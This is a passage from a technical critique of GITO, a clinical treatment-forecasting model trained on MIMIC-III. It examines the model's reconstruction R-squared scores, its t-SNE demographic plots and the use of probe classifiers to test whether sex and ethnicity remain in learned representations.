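After training the treatment model, Zhang and colleagues freeze its encoder. Their decoder is a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network. At each hour, it takes in a 48-number representation of the patient and updates a 25-number hidden state, which retains information from earlier hours. A linear layer then uses the hidden state to predict all the patient's time-varying measurements and fixed characteristics. The team trains the decoder for 300 epochs and keeps the version with the lowest validation loss.

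The decoder's 25-dimensional hidden state is narrow for reconstructing the MIMIC-III data, which have 29 time-varying measurements plus age, gender and ethnicity. Because the last layer is linear, the decoder's predictions at any hour can vary in at most 25 independent directions, however much information the representation holds. This may do little harm, because many measurements are nearly redundant. For example, systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure move together, as do haemoglobin and haematocrit. A developer can check by counting how many principal components explain, say, 98% of the variance in the original data. If the count is well above 25, the decoder is too narrow to recover everything.

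The decoder's memory can instead make the score overstate the information available to the outcome network. GITO's outcome network forecasts the next hour from the current vector and the treatment, but the decoder can also use vectors from earlier hours. If the encoder drops the patient's glucose from the current vector, the decoder may still recover it from an earlier one. A decoder limited to the current vector would give a fairer measure.

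Missing data also affect the scores. The team fills gaps by repeating the last recorded value, so a laboratory result measured once a day can appear in the data up to 24 times. The decoder's loss leaves out the hours after a patient's stay ends, but it treats repeated values the same as new measurements. Scoring only the hours with a new measurement would show whether the representation tracks changes in the patient.

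Zhang and colleagues compute $R^2$ on the same validation patients they used to choose the decoder. This makes the scores slightly too high, though probably by about the same amount for every encoder.

### What GITO's decoder recovered

The team compared the reconstruction loss for four balancing objectives: CRN's gradient reversal, the Causal Transformer's domain confusion, ACTIN's adversarial loss and sMMD. The loss was lowest with sMMD throughout training, and the gap widened.

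However, this ranking may not come from intensive care data. The paper's overview lists the experiment among those on simulated tumours, where there is little to reconstruct beyond the tumour's size and a label for the type of patient. Recovering those would not show that an encoder preserves blood gases or heart rate.

The $\Delta R^2$ results do come from MIMIC-III. They compare sMMD with ACTIN's adversarial loss, which the paper calls MINE:

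| Variable | $\Delta R^2$, adversarial | $\Delta R^2$, sMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial oxygen | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Heart rate | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Glucose | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Breathing rate, inspired oxygen, coma score | Positive | Negative |
| Bicarbonate | About −0.12 | Near zero |
| Magnesium, cholesterol, pH | Near zero | Near zero |

The sMMD encoder preserved more information than the adversarial encoder about most variables in the table. It also did better on all seven variables that Zhang and colleagues call clinically decisive: arterial oxygen, heart rate, breathing rate, inspired oxygen, the coma score, and two that are not in the table, arterial carbon dioxide and the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths. The adversarial encoder did better on bicarbonate by roughly 0.12, a larger gap than sMMD's advantage on glucose.

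The choice of decisive variables favours sMMD. The seven variables exclude bicarbonate, although in another experiment the team gave language models criteria for taking patients off a ventilator that included it. Those criteria also included pH, which the paper describes as having minimal direct influence on treatment. The seven also exclude blood pressure, which is central to the decision to give a vasopressor.

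The decoder reconstructed breathing rate, inspired oxygen and the coma score better from the sMMD encoder than from the unbalanced one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random sampling acts as a regularizer and improves reconstruction. That is possible, but the unbalanced encoder was trained only to forecast blood pressure, which doesn't require keeping every measurement, so any change to its training could change which ones it keeps. Chance differences between training runs could have the same effect. The team gives 95% confidence intervals over ten runs, but it would also be useful to train two sets of unbalanced encoders from different random seeds and compute $\Delta R^2$ between them. If they differ by 0.03 or more, a difference of 0.03 between the sMMD and unbalanced encoders means little.

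A $\Delta R^2$ near zero means only that the decoder recovered a variable about equally well from both encoders, even if it recovered almost nothing from either. If it recovered 2% of the variance in cholesterol from one encoder and 1% from the other, $\Delta R^2$ would be 0.01, but neither representation would be useful for estimating cholesterol. The caption to the published figure equates a value near zero with full preservation, but the paper reports only the differences, not the $R^2$ values behind them, so it's unclear which variables GITO preserved and which it never stored.

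The extra information also made no visible difference to forecasts at the same hospital, where ACTIN's error was almost the same with sMMD as with its adversary. Information about oxygen and glucose may matter more for other outcomes or for patients at other hospitals, but $\Delta R^2$ can't show whether it does.

### Poor reconstruction may mean a weak decoder

Good reconstruction on new patients proves that the representation contains the information, but poor reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a better decoder might have found it. Freezing the encoder stops it from adapting to the decoder, but the score still depends on what the decoder can learn. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that freezing makes the score reflect only the content of the representation, "not the decoder's capacity".

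Suppose a representation holds two numbers, $s$ and $s\times x$, where $x$ is the patient's standardised heart rate and $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Neither number is correlated with $x$, so a linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0, but a decoder that can multiply the two numbers recovers $x$ exactly.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this dependence in image networks. They tried to reconstruct each layer's input from its output, first with a linear decoder and then with increasingly wide nonlinear ones. Where the layer compressed its input, wider decoders kept recovering more, so they treat $R^2$ as a lower bound on how much of the input can be recovered.

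Comparisons between encoders were more dependable than the scores themselves. Spiridonov and colleagues also computed how much more of the input they could recover from a trained layer than from one with random weights. The sign of that difference stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases when they switched from the linear decoder to the widest one. This partly supports GITO's use of $\Delta R^2$, although the evidence comes from images.

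A developer can run the same kind of check with a linear decoder, a small network and a large one. If $R^2$ stops rising as the decoder grows, the low scores are more likely to reflect the representation rather than a weak decoder. Training the large decoder on shuffled targets, pairing each vector with another patient's measurements, shows how much it can fit by memorization alone. An encoder with random weights is also a useful baseline, because even an untrained network passes on some of its input.

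### How much information a drop in R-squared represents

The same $\Delta R^2$ can represent a large loss of information or a small one, depending on where $R^2$ started. Mutual information puts a number on the loss. If a variable $X$ has a normal distribution with variance $v$, then its mutual information with the representation $B$ satisfies

$$I(X;B)\ \ge\ -\tfrac12\log_2(1-R^2)\ \text{ bits}.$$

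The proof compares the entropy of $X$ before and after seeing $B$. The entropy before is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,v)$. The entropy after can't exceed that of the decoder's error, which has a mean square of $(1-R^2)v$. Among errors with that mean square, normally distributed ones have the highest entropy, $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,(1-R^2)v)$. Subtracting this from the first entropy leaves $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-R^2)$.

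The bound is exact when $X$ and $B$ are jointly normal and the decoder is the best possible. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses a similar result to justify squared reconstruction error as a training loss, because under a normal error model, reducing that error raises a lower bound on the information retained.

| $R^2$ without balancing | $R^2$ with balancing | $\Delta R^2$ | Fall in the bound, bits | Rise in typical error |
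|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 38% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

Heart rate in the MIMIC-III cohort has a standard deviation of about 15 beats per minute. If the decoder's R² fell from 0.90 to 0.81, its typical error would rise from 4.7 to 6.5 beats per minute. An equal fall from 0.30 to 0.21 would raise the error from 12.5 to 13.3, but the decoder would already have been of little use at 0.30.

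GITO's figure for arterial oxygen could therefore correspond to very different falls in the bound, depending on the unbalanced encoder's $R^2$. With an $R^2$ of 0.95, the bound would have fallen by 0.74 bits under adversarial balancing and 0.42 bits under sMMD. With an $R^2$ of 0.40, it would have fallen by 0.10 and 0.05 bits respectively.

The bound assumes a normal distribution, and some clinical variables are far from normal. The coma score, for example, has a maximum of 15 and averages 13.5 in the cohort. For variables like this, the change in typical error is easier to defend than a figure in bits.

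### Averages can hide the variable that matters

A single reconstruction loss averages over variables, so accurate reconstruction of many unimportant variables can hide poor reconstruction of the one a doctor needs. Suppose a record has ten variables, each standardised to variance 1, so the mean squared error for each is $1-R^2$.

| Encoder | $R^2$ for the nine other variables | $R^2$ for the decisive variable | Average loss |
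|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.150 |

Encoder A has a lower loss than encoder B, but its representation is almost useless for estimating the decisive variable. The information bound guarantees that A's representation contains at least 0.16 bits about that variable, compared with at least 1.37 bits for B's.

Redundant measurements distort the average further. If a record has three blood pressure values and one lactate value, blood pressure gets three times the weight of lactate. A decoder may also estimate one variable from others, such as mean pressure from systolic and diastolic, so adding up the information across variables would count some of it more than once.

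Even the $R^2$ for a single variable is an average over patients. Suppose mean pressure has a standard deviation of 11 mmHg and falls below 60 in 5% of hours, typically by 5 mmHg. A representation that recorded all those low pressures as 60, and every other pressure exactly, would still have an $R^2$ of 0.99. But it would lose the difference between a pressure of 58 and one of 45, which could decide whether the patient needs a vasopressor. For variables that guide treatment, a developer should also report the error within the range where doctors make the decision.

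### Perfect balance puts a ceiling on R-squared

Some loss of treatment-related information is unavoidable, and the minimum is easy to calculate. Let a share $p$ of patients be treated, and let a variable have mean $m_1$ in treated patients, $m_0$ in untreated patients and variance $v$ overall. If the representation is perfectly balanced, the decoder's predictions must have the same average, $c$, in both groups. In each group the mean squared error is at least the squared distance between $c$ and that group's true mean, so

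$$\text{MSE}\ \ge\ p(m_1-c)^2+(1-p)(m_0-c)^2\ \ge\ p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)^2.$$

Dividing by $v$ gives

$$R^2\ \le\ 1-\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)^2}{v}.$$

In GITO's cohort, patients receive vasopressors in about 16% of hours. If mean pressure were 8 mmHg lower in those hours, with an overall standard deviation of 11 mmHg, no decoder could reconstruct it from a perfectly balanced vector with an $R^2$ above 0.93. If the $R^2$ were 0.98 without balancing, perfect balancing would therefore lower it by at least 0.05.

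If the balanced encoder's $R^2$ for a variable is above that variable's ceiling, the treatment groups can't be fully balanced, so a $\Delta R^2$ of zero isn't always a good result. Applying this test to GITO would require the actual $R^2$ values and a decoder that uses only the current hour's vector.

### Recovering the record also recovers sex and ethnicity

GITO's decoder learns to reconstruct the patient's physiology and fixed characteristics, including gender and ethnicity. If it succeeds, the representation still contains those characteristics. A low total loss is therefore partly evidence against the claim that GITO removes demographic information, unless the developer reports those variables separately.

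*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) proves a general form of this conflict for discrete data. A representation that allows good reconstruction of a whole input must keep every factor that the input determines. Sex is a column in the patient's record, so a representation that leaves almost no uncertainty about the record also leaves almost no uncertainty about sex. If only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the whole record remained, someone could use the representation to guess the patient's sex correctly at least 95% of the time.

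The appendix to the GITO paper describes computing $R^2$ separately for time-varying and fixed variables. The published results cover clinical measurements but not gender or ethnicity, so they don't show whether the decoder recovered either.

Squared error would be a poor way to report them anyway. The team encodes each category as a column of zeros and ones. If a share $p$ of patients belongs to a group, predicting $p$ for everyone gives a squared error of $p(1-p)$:

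| Column | Share of GITO's sample | Squared error of the mean-only prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 56.5% | 0.246 |
| European descent | 71.2% | 0.205 |
| African descent | 7.7% | 0.071 |
| Latino descent | 2.9% | 0.028 |
| Asian descent | 2.4% | 0.023 |

The same prediction for a standardised variable such as heart rate has an error of about 1. So a decoder that learned nothing about Asian descent would have a lower error on that column than a decoder with an $R^2$ of 0.95 would have on heart rate.

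If GITO's decoder recovered ethnicity badly, that would be weak evidence that the encoder had removed it. Perfectly recovering all six ethnic categories in the cohort table would lower the summed error by only 0.47, less than half as much as perfectly recovering one standardised measurement. A decoder with 25 hidden units can therefore lower its loss more by using them for physiology. Training a separate classifier for each demographic attribute avoids this competition with physiology.

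Leaving gender and ethnicity out of the decoder's targets would make the loss easier to interpret, but it wouldn't remove the conflict, because anyone with the representation could reconstruct the vital signs and use them to predict ethnicity. Velichkovska and colleagues could still tell Black from White patients with an AUROC of about 0.63 when they left out oxygen saturation and used only heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. A classifier should be able to do about as well using any representation from which those measurements can be accurately reconstructed.

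The ceiling on $R^2$ also applies when an encoder removes information about demographic groups, with the variance between group averages replacing the treatment term. For the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients in GITO's cohort table, differences between group averages make up about 3% of the variance in diastolic pressure. A representation with no information about ethnicity could therefore have an $R^2$ of up to 0.97 for diastolic pressure.

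The lost 3% is systematic, though it looks small. A representation could reach the ceiling by storing how far each patient's pressure is from the average for their ethnic group. A White patient at 60 mmHg and a Black patient at 65 would then get nearly the same value, because both are close to their group's average. The decoder could distinguish the two pressures only if it also received the patient's ethnicity. GITO's outcome network receives only the representation and the treatment, so it couldn't correct for the difference either.

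Giving the decoder the demographic attributes as separate inputs partly avoids the conflict, because the representation no longer has to contain them for reconstruction to succeed. *A Demographic-Conditioned Variational Autoencoder for fMRI Distribution Sampling and Removal of Confounds* conditions a model of brain scans on demographics and tests whether its internal features are then uncorrelated with those demographics. For a model like GITO, a developer could compare a decoder that receives only demographics with one that also receives the representation. The gain in $R^2$ would show how much information about physiology the representation adds beyond what demographics already predict.

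### Reconstruction as part of training

GITO's decoder can't influence what the encoder keeps, because the team trains it afterwards. An autoencoder trains both networks together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever the decoder needs. An adversarial autoencoder adds a third network that predicts an unwanted attribute from the representation. *scPER*, a method for analysing gene expression in tumours, uses this design to remove unwanted variation such as batch effects. In outline, the encoder and decoder minimize

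$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2-\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $x$ is the original record, $\hat x$ is its reconstruction and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the third network's error.

Sarullo and Swamidass (2024) applied this approach to self-reported race in *Understanding and mitigating the impact of race with adversarial autoencoders*. They report an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting race from the representation, no better than guessing, while representations built with other approaches still clearly revealed race. They also report that the representation keeps important information needed to reconstruct the dataset.

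The adversarial autoencoder is a more direct attempt to remove demographic information than GITO. Its training penalizes information about race and rewards keeping the rest of the record, whereas GITO's training loss does neither. The ceiling on $R^2$ also makes the combination of results plausible, because an encoder can hide race and still preserve most of the variance in measurements that differ only slightly between groups.

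Removing information about race still discarded information about related variables. For these variables, the adversarial autoencoder's representation had an $R^2$ of 0.003, compared with 0.08 for a model that included race. Even 0.08 is low, but almost all of that predictive information was lost. Whether the loss matters depends on the variables. Losing a marker of where patients live may be intended, but losing part of a kidney measurement could affect treatment.

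When reconstruction is part of the training loss, a low reconstruction loss partly reflects how well the encoder and decoder have adapted to each other. Similarly, low accuracy from the training adversary partly reflects that the encoder was trained against that particular network. Both results are more convincing when the developer freezes the encoder and repeats the tests with newly trained networks, as *AI alignment in medical imaging* does with new classifiers for race.

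## Testing whether sex and ethnicity can still be read from the representation

GITO's evidence for "demographic neutrality" is a set of coloured plots that Zhang and colleagues made with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near. Such a plot can reveal strong clustering, but it can also look well mixed when a classifier could identify most patients' sex from the same vectors.

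### How t-SNE draws its map

For each patient $i$, t-SNE converts the distances between representations into probabilities of being a neighbour:

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert b_i-b_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each patient. The algorithm adjusts each width $\sigma_i$ until $2^{H_i}$ equals the perplexity, where $H_i$ is the entropy of patient $i$'s probabilities in bits. If 30 neighbours shared the probability equally, the perplexity would be 30. The widths are larger where patients are sparse and smaller where they are dense, so the size of a cluster on the map means little.

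Next, t-SNE averages the two directions, $p_{ij}=(p_{j\mid i}+p_{i\mid j})/2n$ for $n$ patients, and gives each patient a position $y_i$ on the page. Positions have neighbour probabilities too:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

The algorithm moves the points step by step to reduce $\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This sum weights each pair by $p_{ij}$, so separating two close neighbours increases it a lot, while misplacing two distant patients relative to each other changes it little. Distances between clusters are therefore unreliable as well.

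Some distortion is unavoidable, because 49 points can all be equally far from one another in 48 dimensions, but only three can on a flat page.

The algorithm never uses sex or ethnicity. Researchers colour the points afterwards and judge by eye whether the colours mix.

### What GITO's plots show

Zhang and colleagues used a perplexity of 30 and 1,000 iterations. On simulated tumour patients with a confounding strength of 10, the treatment groups separated clearly without balancing but mixed well at every time step with sMMD. On MIMIC-III, they coloured the sMMD representations by age, gender and ethnicity. Gender and ethnicity looked evenly mixed, while age formed a gradient, with patients over 90 in a separate cluster.

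The team takes the even mixing as a sign that the representation carries no gender or ethnic bias. They attribute the age pattern to real physiological differences: very old patients have less organ reserve and process drugs differently.

However, the demographic plots have no unbalanced encoder as a baseline. The published MIMIC-III plots show only the sMMD encoder, and the comparison with an unbalanced encoder uses the simulated patients, who have no sex or ethnicity. An encoder trained only to forecast blood pressure might mix men and women just as well, so we can't conclude that balancing caused the mixing.

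The age cluster may also be an artifact of how MIMIC-III records age. The database disguises the exact ages of patients over 89, who appear to be about 300 years old unless an analyst corrects the data. GITO's cohort table gives a mean age only for patients up to 89 and just a count for the rest, who make up 5.4% of the sample. If the encoder received 300 as an ordinary number, standardization would put these patients about 4 standard deviations above the mean and nearly everyone else within about 1 standard deviation of it. That would produce a separate cluster even if the oldest patients were physiologically no different from patients of 85. Retraining the encoder with ages capped at 90 would show whether the cluster remains.

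Even a real age gradient could come from the age column, since age is an input to the encoder. The plot can't show whether the encoder has learned how ageing affects the body or has copied the patient's age.

### What a well-mixed plot can hide

Small groups are especially hard to judge by eye in a plot. Asian patients make up 2.4% of GITO's sample, so if ethnicity played no role, a patient's 30 nearest neighbours would include 0.7 Asian patients on average, and about half of all patients would have none. Even if Asian patients had three times as many Asian neighbours as expected, that would be only about 2 in 30, and the plot would still look mixed.

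Counting neighbours in the original 48 dimensions would reveal this pattern. The 119 Asian patients would have about 250 Asian neighbours in total instead of 84. A developer can shuffle the ethnicity labels among patients many times to see how often chance alone produces a count this high.

The problem gets worse if each point is an hour rather than a patient. A typical stay in the cohort has about 45 hours, so many of a point's nearest neighbours may come from the same patient. The map then consists of many small single-coloured clumps, which can look like even mixing from a distance. The neighbour count should exclude other hours from the same patient.

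Information can also be invisible because it occupies only a small part of the vector. Suppose GITO's 48 coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 within each sex. Men and women have the same average in 47 of them, and their averages differ by 2 in the other.

- Two patients of the same sex have an average squared distance of $2\times48=96$.
- Two patients of opposite sex have an average of $96+2^2=100$.
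- A classifier that uses the one informative coordinate has an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

The ordinary distance rises by only 2%, from about 9.8 to 10. By a rough calculation for a few thousand patients, 18 to 20 of a patient's 30 nearest neighbours would have the same sex, compared with 15 by chance. A plot might show a slight shift in colour or no obvious pattern. The classifier would still rank a random man and a random woman correctly 92% of the time.

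Shrinking the informative coordinate tenfold hides it almost completely from a comparison of average squared distances, which become 94.02 and 94.06. The AUROC is still 0.92 because the difference between the sexes shrinks along with the spread within each sex. The outcome network can reverse the shrinking by multiplying the coordinate by ten, and so still use all of its information.

Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector of fake face images to behave consistently across six groups defined by gender and skin tone. They then plotted its features with UMAP, another method that tries to preserve neighbours. The six groups looked more mixed than they did for two older detectors, but the researchers warned against concluding that the group information was gone, and trained a linear classifier to check.

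Always guessing the largest group would have been right 17.0% of the time. The classifier was right 41.1% and 37.7% of the time for the new detector and one of the older ones, though the paper's wording leaves it unclear which figure belongs to which. Either way, it identified the group from the new detector's features more than twice as often as guessing would. For a third detector, whose colours overlapped most in the plots, the classifier was right 22.1% of the time. The plots were therefore correct about which detector's features contained the least group information, but they made the new detector's features look much more neutral than they were.

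### Training a new classifier on the frozen representation

A classifier probe replaces the judgment by eye with a measurement. For a model like GITO, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute representations for patients it has never seen.
2. Split those patients into training, validation and test sets. Use one vector per patient, such as the one at hour 24, or keep all of a patient's hours in the same set.
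3. Train several new classifiers to predict sex, and several more for ethnicity. Include a linear one and at least two nonlinear ones, and weight the patients so that each group counts equally.
4. Choose the settings on the validation patients, then compute the AUROC on the test patients for each pair of groups.
5. Compute a confidence interval by resampling whole patients, because hours from the same stay are not independent.
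6. Repeat all of this for an encoder trained with $\lambda=0$.
7. Repeat it again with the demographic labels shuffled among patients.

Parikh and colleagues used five classifiers as probes: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three small neural networks. They trained these probes on data reserved for this purpose. The encoder's vectors for the patients it was trained on may differ from its vectors for new patients, so a probe that used the training patients might not show how the model would behave in a hospital.

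As with the reconstruction decoder, the test should include a nonlinear classifier, which can easily detect information that a linear one misses, and records from one patient must not appear in both the training and test sets.

Splitting reports at random can easily put the same patient in both the training and test sets. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues, 2026) used 3.5 million pathology reports from 1.08 million patients, or about three each. For a patient with three reports, a random split with 70% of reports in training would give each test report a 91% chance of having at least one other report from that patient in the training set.

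Accuracy is a poor measure when groups differ in size. White patients account for 84.2% of cases in the same dataset, so a classifier that always predicts "White" is 84.2% accurate. In GITO's sample, it would be 71.2% accurate. Always predicting the largest group doesn't raise AUROC, but an AUROC for each pair of groups is still necessary, because a single average can hide a group that the classifier identifies easily.

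Shivanna and colleagues also removed individual coordinates. Of the 400 coordinates in their representation, 12 ranked among the 50 most important both for identifying the cancer site and for predicting race. Removing all 12 lowered accuracy for the cancer site by only 0.07%, but four of the remaining coordinates then ranked in the top 50 for both tasks. These four carried 6.6% of the race classifier's total importance, about the same as the original 12. The researchers conclude that information about race is spread across many coordinates, and they describe the removal as a sensitivity check.

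In the 48-coordinate example, if the same difference between men and women is spread equally over all the coordinates, each coordinate alone gives an AUROC of only 0.58, but all 48 together still give 0.92. Deleting 12 of them lowers the AUROC only to 0.89. A developer therefore has to train a new classifier on the remaining coordinates to find out whether deletion worked.

**A probe needs enough patients to detect a weak signal.** If a representation contains no information about two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ test patients, the AUROC still varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

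$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1n_2}}.$$

GITO's test set has 750 patients, which gives approximately these ranges:

| Groups | Test patients | Where 95% of AUROCs fall by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 424 and 326 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| Black and White | 57 and 534 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Hispanic and White | 21 and 534 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Asian and White | 18 and 534 | 0.36 to 0.64 |

An AUROC of 0.60 would be strong evidence that the representation contains information about sex, but very little evidence that it distinguishes Asian from White patients. Each GITO experiment used only 5,000 of the 25,186 eligible patients, which leaves about 20,000 who were not used to train the encoder, including roughly 1,550 Black, 670 Hispanic and 510 Asian patients. Training the probe on half of them and testing it on the other half would narrow the range of AUROCs expected by chance for Asian and White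 patients to between 0.46 and 0.54.

Comparing the balanced encoder with one trained without the balancing penalty shows how much of the result is due to balancing. If the AUROC for sex is 0.80 without the penalty and 0.55 with it, balancing removed most of what the probe could find, but if it is 0.55 for both encoders, balancing made no difference.

With shuffled labels, the AUROC should average 0.5. A higher average points to a mistake, such as including hours from the same patient in both the training and test sets. A developer can also check that the probe can detect a signal by adding a small, known difference between men and women to the vectors and confirming that the AUROC rises as expected.

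As with the decoder, a low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, though an AUROC near 0.5 from several strong classifiers and thousands of patients makes it unlikely that much remains.

### Why fooling the training adversary is not enough

As noted earlier, the encoder trains specifically to defeat the adversary, so the adversary's failure is weak evidence that the information has gone.

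Suppose the encoder gives men a value of +1 and women −1. Once the adversary learns this rule, the encoder swaps the signs at its next update, and the adversary gets every patient wrong until it learns the new rule. Then the encoder swaps the signs again. If the adversary is right half the time, its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, even though each patient's sex can always be read perfectly from the vector. When the developer freezes the encoder, a new classifier can learn the current rule almost immediately.

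An adversary can fail to predict sex or ethnicity because it is too small or learns too slowly, even when the representation still encodes them. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg's adversary fell to chance accuracy during training, but a classifier trained afterwards on the finished representations did substantially better than chance.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that most well-known methods still fail to remove demographic information accurately, and say their results agree with 2024 work by Cerrato and colleagues. In their own X-ray experiments, a new classifier could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.95 after adversarial training. Sarullo and Swamidass, however, lowered the AUROC for race to 0.5 with an adversarial autoencoder. Adversarial removal can sometimes work, but a developer has to test the finished encoder to know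 whether it has.

Likewise, a treatment classifier that fails during training, or a t-SNE plot with well-mixed treatment groups, doesn't prove that the representation is balanced across treatments. The probe procedure can test this too, with the treatment given at each hour as the label.

### A successful removal in chest X-rays

*AI alignment in medical imaging* compares representations of chest X-rays before and after an adjustment for race. The researchers first trained an encoder to compress the X-rays, then trained a second network to shift each compressed vector in a direction that reduced an estimate of its mutual information with the patient's self-reported race.

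To test the result, they froze both networks and trained new classifiers on the original and the shifted vectors. They used 3,000 images from each of two datasets, with 1,000 each from White, Black and Asian patients, and set aside 10% for testing. The table shows the AUROC for telling each group from the other two, averaged over the groups:

| Dataset | Classifier | Original vector | Shifted vector |
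|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Neural network | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| CheXpert | Linear | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Neural network | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Linear | 0.79 | 0.51 |

The comparison includes new classifiers, equal groups and a measurement before removal, which are much of what GITO's plots lack. The nonlinear classifier found more information about race than the linear one in all four comparisons, which shows the value of including one.

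The test sets had only about 100 images per group. In a single test of that size comparing one group against the other two, chance alone can move the AUROC by about 0.07 in either direction. The AUROC of 0.55 for MIMIC-CXR is therefore compatible with either no remaining information or a weak signal. A larger test would help, ideally on images that were not used to train the shifting network, since the network may work better on its training data.

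The researchers ran a weaker test on whole images. They took classifiers that could tell two racial groups apart with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 and applied them, without retraining, to images converted from one group to the other. The AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.59. A classifier trained only on real images might miss traces that a new one would detect. However, the researchers also trained new classifiers to tell real images of one group from images converted to that group, and these reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.58, which largely resolves this concern.

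These probes measure only race, so a developer also has to test whether the representation still contains the signs of disease.

### Why accurate physiology reveals ethnicity

Diastolic pressure and several other measurements differ between the ethnic groups in GITO's sample. The table gives the mean for White and Black patients, with the standard deviation in brackets. All values except age are averages over the first 24 hours. The last column is the AUROC that each variable would give on its own if it were normally distributed.

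| Variable | White | Black | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 77.8 (10.5) | 82.2 (11.2) | 0.61 |
| Age, for patients up to 89 | 64.2 (16.3) | 58.3 (17.9) | 0.60 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.25 (1.13) | 1.83 (2.17) | 0.59 |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 18.5 (3.9) | 19.4 (4.4) | 0.56 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 137 (37) | 145 (48) | 0.55 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 84.8 (15.2) | 87.3 (16.5) | 0.55 |

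None of the six variables alone identifies a patient's ethnicity with any confidence, but a classifier that combined them would have an AUROC of about 0.69 if they were independent. Correlations between the variables could make the true AUROC higher or lower. The estimate for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is also rough, because its large spread among Black patients suggests that a minority with very high values accounts for much of the difference in means.

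Age complicates Zhang and colleagues' interpretation. They present the age gradient as a sign that the representation keeps useful physiology, but age also partly predicts ethnicity in their sample. Hispanic patients average 53.8 years, about 10 years younger than White patients, so age alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.67. If a classifier can recover age accurately from the representation, it can also recover some information about ethnicity, however well the colours for each ethnic group mix in a plot.

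Treatment balancing might remove some of this information if doctors treat ethnic groups differently. The same table reports an average of 4.2 hours on vasopressors for White patients and 2.4 for Black patients. But these figures don't fit the average of 7.4 hours reported for the whole sample. The 795 patients outside the four listed groups would have to average about 26 hours to produce that figure, which seems implausible. The table is therefore poor evidence of how much ethnic information the penalty could remove.

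### Testing for information beyond the clinical variables

An AUROC of 0.70 for predicting ethnicity could mean that GITO's encoder copied the ethnicity column, or only that it recorded blood pressure, creatinine and age accurately. A developer can tell these apart by testing whether the representation reveals more about ethnicity than the clinical variables already do.

The developer first agrees with clinicians on a list of variables, $C$, that the model has good reason to use. One classifier then predicts the demographic group $S$ from $C$ alone, and another predicts it from $C$ together with the representation $B$. The improvement in their average log loss on new patients estimates the conditional mutual information

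$$I(S;B\mid C)=H(S\mid C)-H(S\mid C,B),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the group. Suppose the clinical variables give an AUROC of 0.72. If adding the representation leaves it at 0.72, there is no sign of extra ethnic information. If adding it raises the AUROC to 0.90, the representation contains something about ethnicity that isn't on the list.

The list has to cover the patient's history as well as the current hour. GITO's encoder uses all past measurements, so a representation could seem to hold extra information about ethnicity only because it encodes yesterday's blood pressure. The classifier that uses $C$ alone also has to be strong. Otherwise, adding $B$ may help only because the encoder has already summarized the history well.

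GITO allows a more direct test because ethnicity is a separate input. The developer can change only the ethnicity column in a new patient's record, run the frozen encoder again and compare the two vectors. If they are identical for every patient, the encoder does not use the column, and any ethnic information in them must come from the other inputs. If they differ, the developer can measure how much the blood pressure forecast changes. The same test works for gender, although some combinations of gender and measurements may be so rare in the training data that the encoder's response is unreliable.

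X-rays have no ethnicity column to change, so *AI alignment in medical imaging* uses a generative model to produce a version of each image with a different race, then tests whether a diagnostic model's predictions change. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew which models were biased, the method flagged 96.1% of the biased models, but also 22.0% of those that were nearly unbiased. Changing a column avoids the errors of a generative model, but it tests only the column's direct effect, not the effect of demographic information contained in the patient's physiological data.

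## Checking accuracy and fairness for each patient group

A probe measures what a representation contains, but fairness depends on how well the finished model works for each group of patients. Even if the representation contains no information about a patient's sex, the model can still make more errors for women than for men.

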